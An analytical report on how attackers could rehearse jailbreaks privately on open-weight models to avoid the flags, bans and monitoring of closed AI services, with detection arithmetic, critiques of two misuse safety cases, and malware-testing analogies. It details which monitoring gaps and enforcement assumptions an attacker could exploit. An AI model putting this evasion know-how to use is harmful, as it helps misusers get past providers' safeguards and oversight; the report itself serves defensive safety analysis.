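# Testing jailbreaks privately on open-weight models before using them on monitored AI services

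## How failed attempts give attackers away, and what private rehearsal would change

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on their own servers, and customers send prompts and receive answers over the internet. Other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the trained parameters of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one of these open-weight models and run it privately. Both kinds of developer usually train their models to refuse requests for help with dangerous tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into computer networks, but users have found ways around that training in both kinds of model. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

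Jailbreaks rarely work the first time. The company that runs a closed service (the monitored provider) can log what users send, review it and act on it. An attacker who spends an afternoon looking for a working prompt therefore leaves a record of refusals, and the provider may notice and close the account. Attackers can try to avoid this through private rehearsal, which means developing the jailbreak on a downloaded model that nobody monitors and sending the monitored provider only the finished prompt. Whether this works depends mostly on transfer, meaning whether a jailbreak developed on one model succeeds on another.

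### The layers of a closed service

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses "defence-in-depth" to mean combining several imperfect safeguards across the model's training, the product around it, and monitoring after release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two closed models released in 2026, both follow this pattern.

The innermost layer is refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model responded to a fixed set of adversarial prompts without its other production safeguards. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biological category and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models.

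Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they score as harmful. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a system without classifiers blocked 14% of held-out jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions, while one with classifiers blocked 95%. On Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides where the answer falls in a list of threats and whether to block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activations while it writes, and if the pattern looks dangerous, it pauses the answer until a further check has finished. Fable 5's classifiers are milder for the user because they hand the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

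*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is a worked example of the written argument a developer might use to justify a release. It acknowledges that jailbreaks can defeat refusal training and, in some conditions, the monitoring models as well.

Failed attempts can also lead to the loss of an account. OpenAI tells developers who build on GPT-5 that if their organisation repeatedly reaches high risk scores, it will get an error and a warning email, and that it will lose access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a developer's application without blocking the others. It lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a reason for a warning, so a failed jailbreak can count against an account even if it produced nothing harmful. The consequences can go beyond bans, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*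 (2026) commits the company to notifying government counterparts when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

### What a provider learns from failures

A flag is a record that an automated check judged a query or answer suspicious. One flag is poor evidence of an attack, because providers deliberately make their filters broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions and that some of the requests they catch are harmless. For a mass-market product, even a few percent of sessions is a very large number. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked jailbreak defences, tested individual safeguards on 100 harmless prompts and found false refusal rates from 8% to 39%, where 8% is the rate for the undefended model. A provider that banned people at the first flag would probably ban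 mostly harmless users, such as biologists, security engineers and curious people.

Repeated blocked requests are much better evidence of an attack than a single one. A biologist may trip a filter now and then, but has no reason to send the same blocked question two hundred times in slightly different wording. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that some attacks consist of hundreds of small variations on one prompt, and that only someone who can look at many requests together can see them. Looking for patterns across queries or accounts is called batch-level monitoring. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers for signs of abuse and treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Google's automated systems and human reviewers also look for attempts to get around safety protections, according to its *Generative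 AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

The trail an attacker leaves depends partly on how long the jailbreak takes to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had jailbroken every model it tried. One model took about ten minutes with a technique that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Most of the leading developers cooperate with this testing, but an outsider who needed seven hours of live probing would be doing it on an account that the provider can close.

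Providers count on failed attempts to expose attackers. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written in June 2026 after a reported bypass, the company said it doubted that any provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Its stated goal at launch was to make the remaining universal jailbreaks (single techniques that work on most harmful questions in a field) slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. OpenAI similarly says that, for biological weapons, it currently relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction for people who probe persistently.

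Providers don't have a complete record of failed attempts, though, because some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety checks for such customers evaluated each interaction on its own, but some risks, including repeated probing of safeguards, can require checking several interactions together. OpenAI's remedy is an automated system that compares related interactions without letting staff read them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe-risk activity. Anthropic at first required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that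 Anthropic dropped this requirement in September 2026 for eligible enterprise customers after they objected. A replacement that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage was due later in the autumn, with zero retention until then. These gaps are useful to attackers who steal enterprise credentials, which Anthropic said had happened in some of the misuse it had seen.

### Finding, checking and using

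A model's provider has no record of jailbreak attempts made on a downloaded copy. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity for policy readers, says that a model running on the user's own machine has no API (the provider's gateway through which every prompt would pass), no logging and no telemetry. The user can also remove the refusal training, or download a copy with it already removed.

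For someone who can already run an open-weight model, the reason to use a monitored one must be that it is more capable. According to the explainer, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones on average, so private rehearsal is a worry only for help that closed models can give and open-weight models can't yet. To rehearse, an attacker needs a local model that still has its refusals in place, because otherwise there is nothing to practise against. This stand-in reproduces only part of the real target. Its refusal training may resemble the target's, but it has no account review, and no classifiers unless the attacker adds some.

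An attacker who wants a closed model's help has to find a jailbreak, check that it works on the real target, and then use it to get that help.

Most failed attempts happen while attackers are searching for a jailbreak, and rehearsal can move that whole search to where the provider can't see it. OpenAI measures Astra's robustness in part by giving an attacker n attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands every one. Warnings and bans keep n small on the live service, while an attacker on a private machine is limited only by time and electricity. Public ratings of jailbreaks do not yet account for this difference. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in 2026 covers how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, but not whether developing it would leave traces.

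However closely the open-weight model resembles the target, attackers can confirm that a jailbreak works on the target only by sending live queries to the monitored provider. A prompt that fails there leaves the same flag as any other failure. Rehearsal can reduce the number of these failures.

An attacker uses the jailbreak entirely in the provider's view, and for some harms this stage is long. OpenAI expects that a would-be bioterrorist would need repeated troubleshooting, tailored to their own situation, over many steps, and Davies describes universal jailbreaks as the tool for this kind of process. Each query goes through the classifiers and may be logged. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks a single behaviour, must return to finding and checking jailbreaks as soon as the next question is of a different kind. If the attacker wants only one good answer, there is hardly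 any use to detect, and rehearsal hides nearly everything that would have looked suspicious.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A short calculation shows roughly how much an attacker gains by hiding the first stage. The inputs are made up, so only the way they combine matters.

Let t be the chance that a single live try works, and d the chance that a failed try leads the provider to act, say by closing the account. Each try then ends in one of three ways. It works, with probability t. It fails and the provider acts, with probability (1 − t)d. Or it fails and nothing happens, in which case the attacker is exactly where they were before and tries again. The uneventful failures change nothing, so only the relative size of the other two outcomes counts, and success comes before detection with probability

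t / (t + (1 − t)d).

In the table, d is 2%. The last column adds the using stage, in which the attacker sends 50 more queries, each with its own 2% risk of detection.

| Chance that a live try works (t) | Success comes before detection | Average number of live tries until one or the other | Success first, and 50 later queries also go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 93% | 5 | 34% |
| 2% | 51% | 25 | 18% |
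| 0.2% | 9% | 46 | 3% |

The bottom row represents an attacker who tries the live service unprepared, and the top row represents one who arrives with a prompt that transfers well. Rehearsal raises the chance of getting in from 9% to 93%. When t is small, the formula is close to t/(t + d), so the result depends mainly on the ratio of t to d. Making prompts ten times as likely to work therefore helps an attacker about as much as the provider becoming ten times worse at acting on failures.

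The using stage is much riskier for the attacker. If each query has a 2% chance of being noticed, the chance that 50 queries all go unnoticed is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, and no amount of rehearsal for the first stage improves it. Even an attacker whose prompt worked on the first try would probably be caught during those 50 queries. At 200 queries, the chance of going unnoticed falls to about 2%.

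These figures assume that an attacker who is detected cannot try again. If a banned attacker can open a new account, a 9% chance of success per account becomes roughly 60% over ten accounts. For this reason, OpenAI asks developers to make sure blocked users cannot sign up again.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats tries as independent, each with the same t and d, when real prompts that share a flaw fail together. Suppose everything an attacker has rehearsed rests on one trick, which has a 20% chance of working on the target. If the trick doesn't work, none of its variations will, and the attacker will keep failing until they give up or the provider steps in. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 20% rather than 93%, even though the average try is as likely to work as before.

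In the using stage, the same kind of dependence favours the attacker. A classifier that misses one prompt of a certain style will tend to miss the next. In the extreme case, the monitoring has a 2% chance of catching every prompt of a given style and a 98% chance of catching none. All 50 queries then go unnoticed 98% of the time, compared with 36% if detections were independent. Layers might also fail together, because a prompt that gets past the model's refusals might get past the classifier for the same reason. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

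The value of d also changes, because providers respond to an account's growing record. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a model with a stricter refusal boundary and monitoring that takes in more context. Earlier flags therefore raise the risk of each new failure and lower the chance that the next try works. The first few failures probably add almost no risk for an attacker, but the fortieth may add a lot. If so, the table understates the value of rehearsal, because someone who needs only five live tries may finish before a pattern is visible.

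Whether private rehearsal is a serious threat therefore depends on two facts that invented numbers can't establish. The first is the value of t for real targets, which is how often a jailbreak perfected on an open-weight model works on a closed service with all its layers switched on. The second is how much detection depends on failed attempts, since a provider that can also recognise a harmful answer after a jailbreak has succeeded loses much less when the failures disappear.

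## Two safety arguments that count on attackers being caught while they try

Two documents from May 2025 argue explicitly that a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough for release. In one, Anthropic defends the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The other describes how a hypothetical developer could argue the same thing with numbers. The hypothetical developer estimates how many hours each ban adds to an attacker's work, while Anthropic relies mostly on friendly testers finding a jailbreak before an attacker does. Private rehearsal therefore weakens a different part of each argument.

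### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic's policy requires once a model could significantly help people with a basic science background to make or use such weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, and applied the protections as a precaution. The policy requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic takes this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledges that a stricter reading is possible.

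Anthropic considers it most likely that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would spend weeks or months on it and need dozens of queries along the way. Such a person needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls a jailbreak with both properties "highly effective". It is less sure that the person would need dozens of queries, because someone might get a good plan from the model in one short session and then carry it out over months without AI. Anthropic provisionally leaves that case out of its main analysis because it thinks a person with months to spend would gain far more from advice they can keep coming back to.

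Private rehearsal hides the search for a jailbreak but not its use, so Anthropic's argument is much weaker if a single session is enough.

The evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes largely from a public challenge run on an earlier version of the classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Later questions were still hard for people who already had a working technique. The last question took at least three hours after the first seven had been answered, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms, so they may be easier to beat.

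Participants spent the 50 hours probing a live system, where they could see what the classifiers blocked. An open-weight stand-in doesn't come with Anthropic's classifiers, so an attacker could do only part of that work on their own machine. The work that still has to be done on the live system is probably harder.

Anthropic describes seven ways an attacker might still get persistent help, which it calls threat variants. It doesn't discuss private rehearsal, so the last column below is this report's own analysis of how rehearsal applies to each variant.

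| Threat variant | Why Anthropic expects little risk | Effect of private rehearsal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The attacker uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Hard to find, quick to patch | Small, since somebody else did the searching |
| 2. The attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone | Friendly testers would probably find it first | Hides much of the search |
| 3. The attacker gets a non-public one from someone else, for example on a black market | The seller must keep it from everyone who would report it, and the purchase itself risks detection | Hides the seller's search, but not the sale |
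| 4. The attacker exploits a trusted customer's exemption | Vetting, monitoring of use, a watch for leaked access keys | Small, since the exemption already lifts the classifiers |
| 5. The attacker steals the model's parameters | Security controls | None |
| 6. Someone else steals them and spreads an unprotected copy | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would notice the copy and act | None |
| 7. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | The classifiers should catch these too | Some, since the attacker can try out wordings locally |

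Anthropic considers variant 1 the most important. Before the new safeguards, public jailbreaks worked on most models and almost anyone could use them. Anthropic now expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day out of every 5 to 10. This forecast is based on the small number of such jailbreaks found in intensive testing, a bounty of up to $26,000 for reporting one, firms that monitor forums and black markets on Anthropic's behalf, and tests of how fast it can patch jailbreaks.

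How useful one open day in ten is to an attacker depends on how the open days are spaced. If they are single days at regular intervals, an attacker with a question waits about four days on average, which is tolerable in a project that takes months. If they come in blocks of ten, the average wait is about 40 days. An attacker with a private jailbreak has no wait as long as the jailbreak still works, which is why variant 2 matters most here.

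### The race to find a jailbreak first

Anthropic thinks variant 2 is unlikely because, it says, an attacker who wanted months of help would have to find the jailbreak well before any of the bounty hunters, other testers and people who post jailbreaks online. Once any of them finds it, Anthropic can respond. This argument doesn't rely on bans. The measures Anthropic adds for ASL-3 are real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, vetted exemptions, the bounty, threat intelligence and rapid patching. Account enforcement appears only in the older baseline standard that ASL-3 builds on.

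Practising on open-weight models changes little in the race between attackers and bounty hunters. Bounty hunters can practise on them too, and unlike attackers, they can fail on the real system without consequences. They are also reasonably well paid. Anthropic calculates that a top bounty for 50 hours of skilled effort comes to $520 an hour.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that friendly testers and attackers will find the same holes. As an invented example, suppose testers take 30 days on average to find a particular hole, with the same chance every day. An attacker who needs 60 days of access then has about a 14% chance of getting them before testers find the hole. If the hole is obscure enough to take testers 180 days on average, the attacker's chance rises to 72%. Anthropic gives no measurement of how often independent searchers find the same jailbreak. It does report that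 training a classifier against one category of jailbreak can protect against quite different ones, so a patch may close a hole that nobody has reported. That helps, but an attacker with unlimited private tries can search in unusual places, and the average time to discovery is a poor guide to how long testers would take to find holes there.

Offline monitoring also matters in this race. "Offline" here refers to when Anthropic reviews traffic, not to attackers working offline. The review happens after the exchange, using classifiers that can be stronger than the real-time ones because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic says it could use this monitoring to spot jailbreaks that people are using and to measure how often people discover new ones. Rehearsal would spoil the measurement, since Anthropic can't count discoveries made on private machines. Spotting jailbreaks in use should still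 work, because a polished jailbreak still produces harmful answers, and a slower, stronger classifier has dozens of chances to detect them.

Even a working jailbreak might not help an attacker much. Anthropic ran a trial with 24 novices who had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had the protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that every jailbreak degrades answers this much.

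The public challenge also gives only weak evidence that private jailbreaks would do less damage. Jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than an unprotected model's, but Anthropic attributes this largely to participants moving on to the next question as soon as they passed. An attacker who needs correct instructions and has months to work in private would keep trying for a fuller answer.

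### A safety case that prices bans

Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* with colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Their imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests and checks the identity of people who open new ones. The evaluation goes like this:

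1. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A novice has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000.
2. In the main evaluation, a red team (people whom the developer pays to attack its own safeguards) tries to get those requests answered. The developer bans nobody. When testers do something that would have cost them the account, the developer tells them so and adds hours to their recorded time. Real bans would leave the testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic.
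3. A separate ban evaluation determines how many hours to add. Another red team tries to get past the identity checks and back onto the service, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The developer only has to do this once for a given set of checks.
4. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against time spent, penalties included. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates from them.
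5. An "uplift model" turns the combined curve into an estimate of yearly harm.

The mathematics of the last step is simple. Let r be a number of requests, and Q the number a novice would make per hour of work with an unprotected model. Without safeguards, the novice gets through r requests in r/Q hours. Let E(r) be the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If p_pre(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t hours with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) the same chance with safeguards on, then

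p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In other words, the safeguards delay the attacker by E(r) and change nothing else. Some attackers give up before they get that far. If a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going, expected yearly harm is

a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

The developer then subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist.

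### Forty hours of work, with and without bans

A small example shows where rehearsal enters. The paper sets no figure for the ban penalty, so all the numbers here are invented.

If a tester spends 40 hours on the live system getting 30 requests answered and triggers four simulated bans, each adding 15 hours, the recorded time is 40 + 60 = 100 hours. If the same person instead spends 35 of those 40 hours on a downloaded model, has prompts that transfer well to the live system, and triggers no bans, the recorded time is 40 hours. The local hours still count because the person has to put them in either way, but there are no longer 60 hours of penalties.

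To convert hours into risk, suppose the whole project takes 200 hours with an unprotected model and attackers succeed only if they finish it. Suppose also that the share of attackers willing to continue for t hours is e^(−t/100), so most give up before finishing. Expected harm is then proportional to the last column.

| How the attacker works | Hours of effort | Bans | Total delay (hours) | Attackers who would last long enough |
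| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards to evade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| Searches only on the live service | 40 | 4 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Rehearses, and the jailbreak transfers well | 40 | 0 | 40 | 9.1% |
| Rehearses, and it needs 15 hours of live repair | 50 | 1 | 65 | 7.1% |
| Rehearses for 35 hours, and nothing transfers | 75 | 4 | 135 | 3.5% |

If the developer's testers all worked on the live service and real attackers rehearsed successfully, the true risk would be about 1.8 times the estimate. The safeguards would cut the risk by a third, not by the 63% estimated in the evaluation. The attacker in the bottom row has wasted 35 hours and would have done better to start on the live service.

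The increase in risk from rehearsal depends mostly on how long a ban delays an attacker, so rehearsal helps attackers most against providers whose bans cause long delays. If getting a new account took two hours, four bans would add only eight hours, and successful rehearsal would raise the risk by about 8%.

The example also assumes that an hour of local work takes as much effort from the attacker as an hour of live work. It may take much less, because a local search can run overnight unattended. The uplift model treats time as the only thing the assistant changes for an attacker, so a developer that counted machine hours as hours of human work would overestimate the delay.

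### Which claims survive

The safety case's red team could practise jailbreaks on a downloaded model before trying them on the monitored service. The red team is allowed any resources that a novice would have, including "other AI models", although the paper never discusses this kind of practice. Contractors have a reason to practise, because they earn a bonus for making the estimated risk as high as possible and every ban penalty lowers that estimate. Bounty participants are paid only for answered requests, so they may not bother.

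One claim in the safety case is that the developer has conservatively estimated and accounted for the time attackers lose to bans. This claim could be false even if the ban evaluation correctly measures the time lost to a single ban, because the number of bans comes from the main evaluation. Testers who search for jailbreaks on the live system will trigger more bans than an attacker who rehearses on an open-weight model first. The developer could fix this with little effort by having some testers rehearse, logging the hours they spend working locally, and analyzing their curves separately, since averaging them with the other testers' curves would hide the problem.

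The claim about fast correction is harder to defend. The imaginary developer promises to fix the deployment within a month of identifying that risk is rising towards its limit. In a simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to every attacker, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a fix within a month would come in time. But the month starts only when the developer notices the rising risk, and it may not notice if someone developed the jailbreak in private and it gets past the output classifiers. However, a private jailbreak serves one attacker or a small group, so the total risk would rise much less than in the simulation.

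Rehearsal does less damage to the claims about using the model, because attackers must still make weeks of live requests and face identity checks. The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people post online, or that bounty hunters submit. Rehearsal would keep an attacker's failed drafts out of that training data, but the other sources would remain.

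Neither argument works well for harms that take only a few requests. Anthropic says its protection is lower there, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* leaves fast-moving threats as an open question. This was less pressing in 2025, when the main worry was a novice who needed months of advice about a weapon. In cybersecurity, one good answer can help an attacker a lot. The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Little harm came of it because, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same, but a flaw that only the strongest model could find would have been more serious. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding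 each step. An attacker using a model like that may need only a few instructions instead of "dozens of queries".

### Enforcement and severity in 2026

The providers' newer documents describe enforcement but don't give the figures, in hours, that a safety case would need. In The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts, and take steps to detect and stop new ones. These measures make each ban a bigger setback for an attacker, but by the arithmetic above they also make rehearsal more attractive. Anthropic's descriptions of Fable put more weight on review after the fact. In its June 2026 announcement that Fable 5 would return, Anthropic listed retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the model's layers of defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, lists "offline monitoring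 and investigation" among the production safeguards.

The tests in that system card, as Anthropic describes them, involve no bans. An automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, sees when a safeguard blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, roughly 88 an hour, without finding a universal jailbreak. An ordinary customer probing at that rate would probably lose the account long before sending that many requests. In the safety case's terms, this is a main evaluation without the ban penalties.

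That makes the results more relevant to private rehearsal, because they never depended on attackers being afraid to fail. The testers also had an advantage over someone practising at home, since they could fail as often as they liked against the real safeguards instead of a stand-in. But their time was limited. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) reported that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had found no universal jailbreak in the original Fable 5 either. A patient or automated attacker could spend far longer than that on a private machine.

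Trajectory Labs' partial successes look more like variant 7. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by having Fable do work that looked harmless in isolation and a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic counts most of what Fable contributed as permitted use. The testers used no universal jailbreak and perhaps did little that would have led to a ban.

Variant 4 has changed as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes recently expanded programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards. As more accounts become exempt from some safeguards, attackers have more accounts worth stealing, and an attacker who steals one has less need of a jailbreak.

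When somebody does report a jailbreak, Anthropic has to decide how seriously to take it. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
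- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 regardless of the other factors. A technique gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

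A universal jailbreak that a skilled attacker has spent months perfecting in private could score highly on the first three axes, but it gets nothing for discoverability, so its total is lower than that of a public jailbreak with the same effects. The lower total is a sensible guide to how many people might be using the technique this week, but it is backwards as a guide to how long the hole will stay open. In the race between attackers and friendly testers, a hole that takes testers 180 days to find is the most likely to give an attacker two months of help. The scale also treats a jailbreak that a trusted researcher is keeping secret like one that is merely hard to find, although a provider should worry about the two very differently.

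Anthropic can correct for this because the summed score is only a minimum, and it can raise the final level where it thinks the formula underestimates the real risk. Its examples include jailbreaks that have no quick fix and jailbreaks that become worse when combined with others. Long private development could be another reason to raise the level, though it isn't on the published list.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security practitioners, predicts that any jailbreak scale will have the same kind of trouble as CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal patching deadlines on it. If an attacker perfects a jailbreak in private, there may be hardly any failed queries to find, so evidence of exploitation would have to come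 from the successful ones.

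## Earlier cases: malware tested in private and attacks on image classifiers

Neither safety argument discusses attackers who practise in private, but malware authors have done this since at least 2009. Before they release a program, they want to know whether antivirus software will recognise it. Anyone can check this by uploading the file to VirusTotal, a website that scans it with many antivirus engines. But VirusTotal stores every file, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out, and legitimate scanning services share what they receive with antivirus companies. Testing malware there can therefore give the attacker away, much as trying out a jailbreak on a monitored account can.

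### Scan4You and AVCheck

Counter-antivirus services sell the same test without sharing files with antivirus companies. Scan4You, which operated from at least 2009, promised customers that it would not pass on information about their files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it had at least thousands of users. One of them tested malware that criminals then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware kit that infected over 11 million computers, and built Scan4You's checks into it.

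The testing was less private than the customers believed. *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, explains why. Scan4You had switched off the reports about scanned files that Trend Micro's software normally sends to the company. But it also let customers check whether their web addresses had a bad reputation, and those lookups went to Trend Micro's servers. Customers usually ran this check just before starting a campaign, so from 2012 Trend Micro could often block the addresses before anyone used them. Jailbreak developers could make a similar mistake by practising on an open-weight model rented from a hosting company, which may keep its own logs.

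Trend Micro passed some of its findings to the FBI, and Scan4You went offline in May 2017 after the arrest of its two main suspects. A year later a federal jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, who had designed and run the service, on two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. The Hacker News (2018) reported his 14-year sentence that September. The court put the losses at $20.5 billion.

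Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to the one large rival still online, but it saw no significant growth there. It concluded that most of the customers had stopped using public testing services. Its data doesn't show whether they gave up testing or continued with antivirus programs installed on a spare computer.

Other services continued to find customers. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest services of this kind in the world. Criminals would disguise their malware, test it on AVCheck or a similar site, and deploy it only if it passed, according to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking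 tools to cybercriminals seized* says investigators made undercover purchases before seizing four domains and a server. CyberScoop (2025) links that seizure to AVCheck and two sister services that disguised malware. The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn off users. They had seized a database of customers' usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*.

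Antivirus companies also have a technical defense, which is to monitor what a program does while it runs. A disguised file can pass a scan and still be detected when it starts encrypting a victim's documents. This is like checking a jailbroken model's answers, but the malware author has an advantage because anyone can install the antivirus product on a spare machine and test against this monitoring too.

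### From the real engine to a stand-in

Antivirus companies have to put their software on customers' computers, so attackers can get hold of it. A file that passed on Scan4You had passed the engines that victims were using, and the result held until the next update. A jailbreak developer has only an open-weight model as a stand-in for the real target, and a jailbreak that works on the stand-in may fail on the target.

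Prosecutors would also find it harder to stop private jailbreak testing. Scan4You and AVCheck were businesses whose servers, payments and customers investigators could trace, but practising on a downloaded model requires no such business. Somebody who sold finished jailbreaks would be easier to investigate.

Researchers have measured how well attacks on image classifiers carry over from a stand-in model to the target. An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see a stop sign.

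In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded pictures of handwritten digits and each service trained a classifier on them automatically, so they didn't know how it worked inside. They then trained a local substitute to imitate each classifier's answers and looked for altered digits that fooled the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misread 78.72% of the altered digits made using a substitute that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and was trained with 6,400 queries to MetaMind. Starting from 150 digits in a standard collection raised this to 84.24%.

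For Amazon and Google, the researchers tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a simpler statistical model (logistic regression). The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misread.

| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, simpler model | Google, neural network | Google, simpler model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
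| 2,000, chosen more economically | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The researchers had to make the 800 queries only once. They made 10,000 altered digits with each substitute, and Amazon's classifier misread more than 9,600 of those made with the better one. A universal jailbreak would be valuable for the same reason, since the attacker would do the hard work only once.

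But this was only partly private rehearsal, because hundreds or thousands of live queries made the substitute so good. Those queries were harmless pictures of digits, which no provider would object to, but anyone training a substitute to imitate a monitored model's refusals would have to send that model many requests that it refuses.

Attackers can skip querying the live service and develop their attack on whatever substitute model they have. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) showed that this could fool Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers didn't know. In its experiments, altered images often made other models give a wrong label, but rarely the specific one the attacker had chosen.

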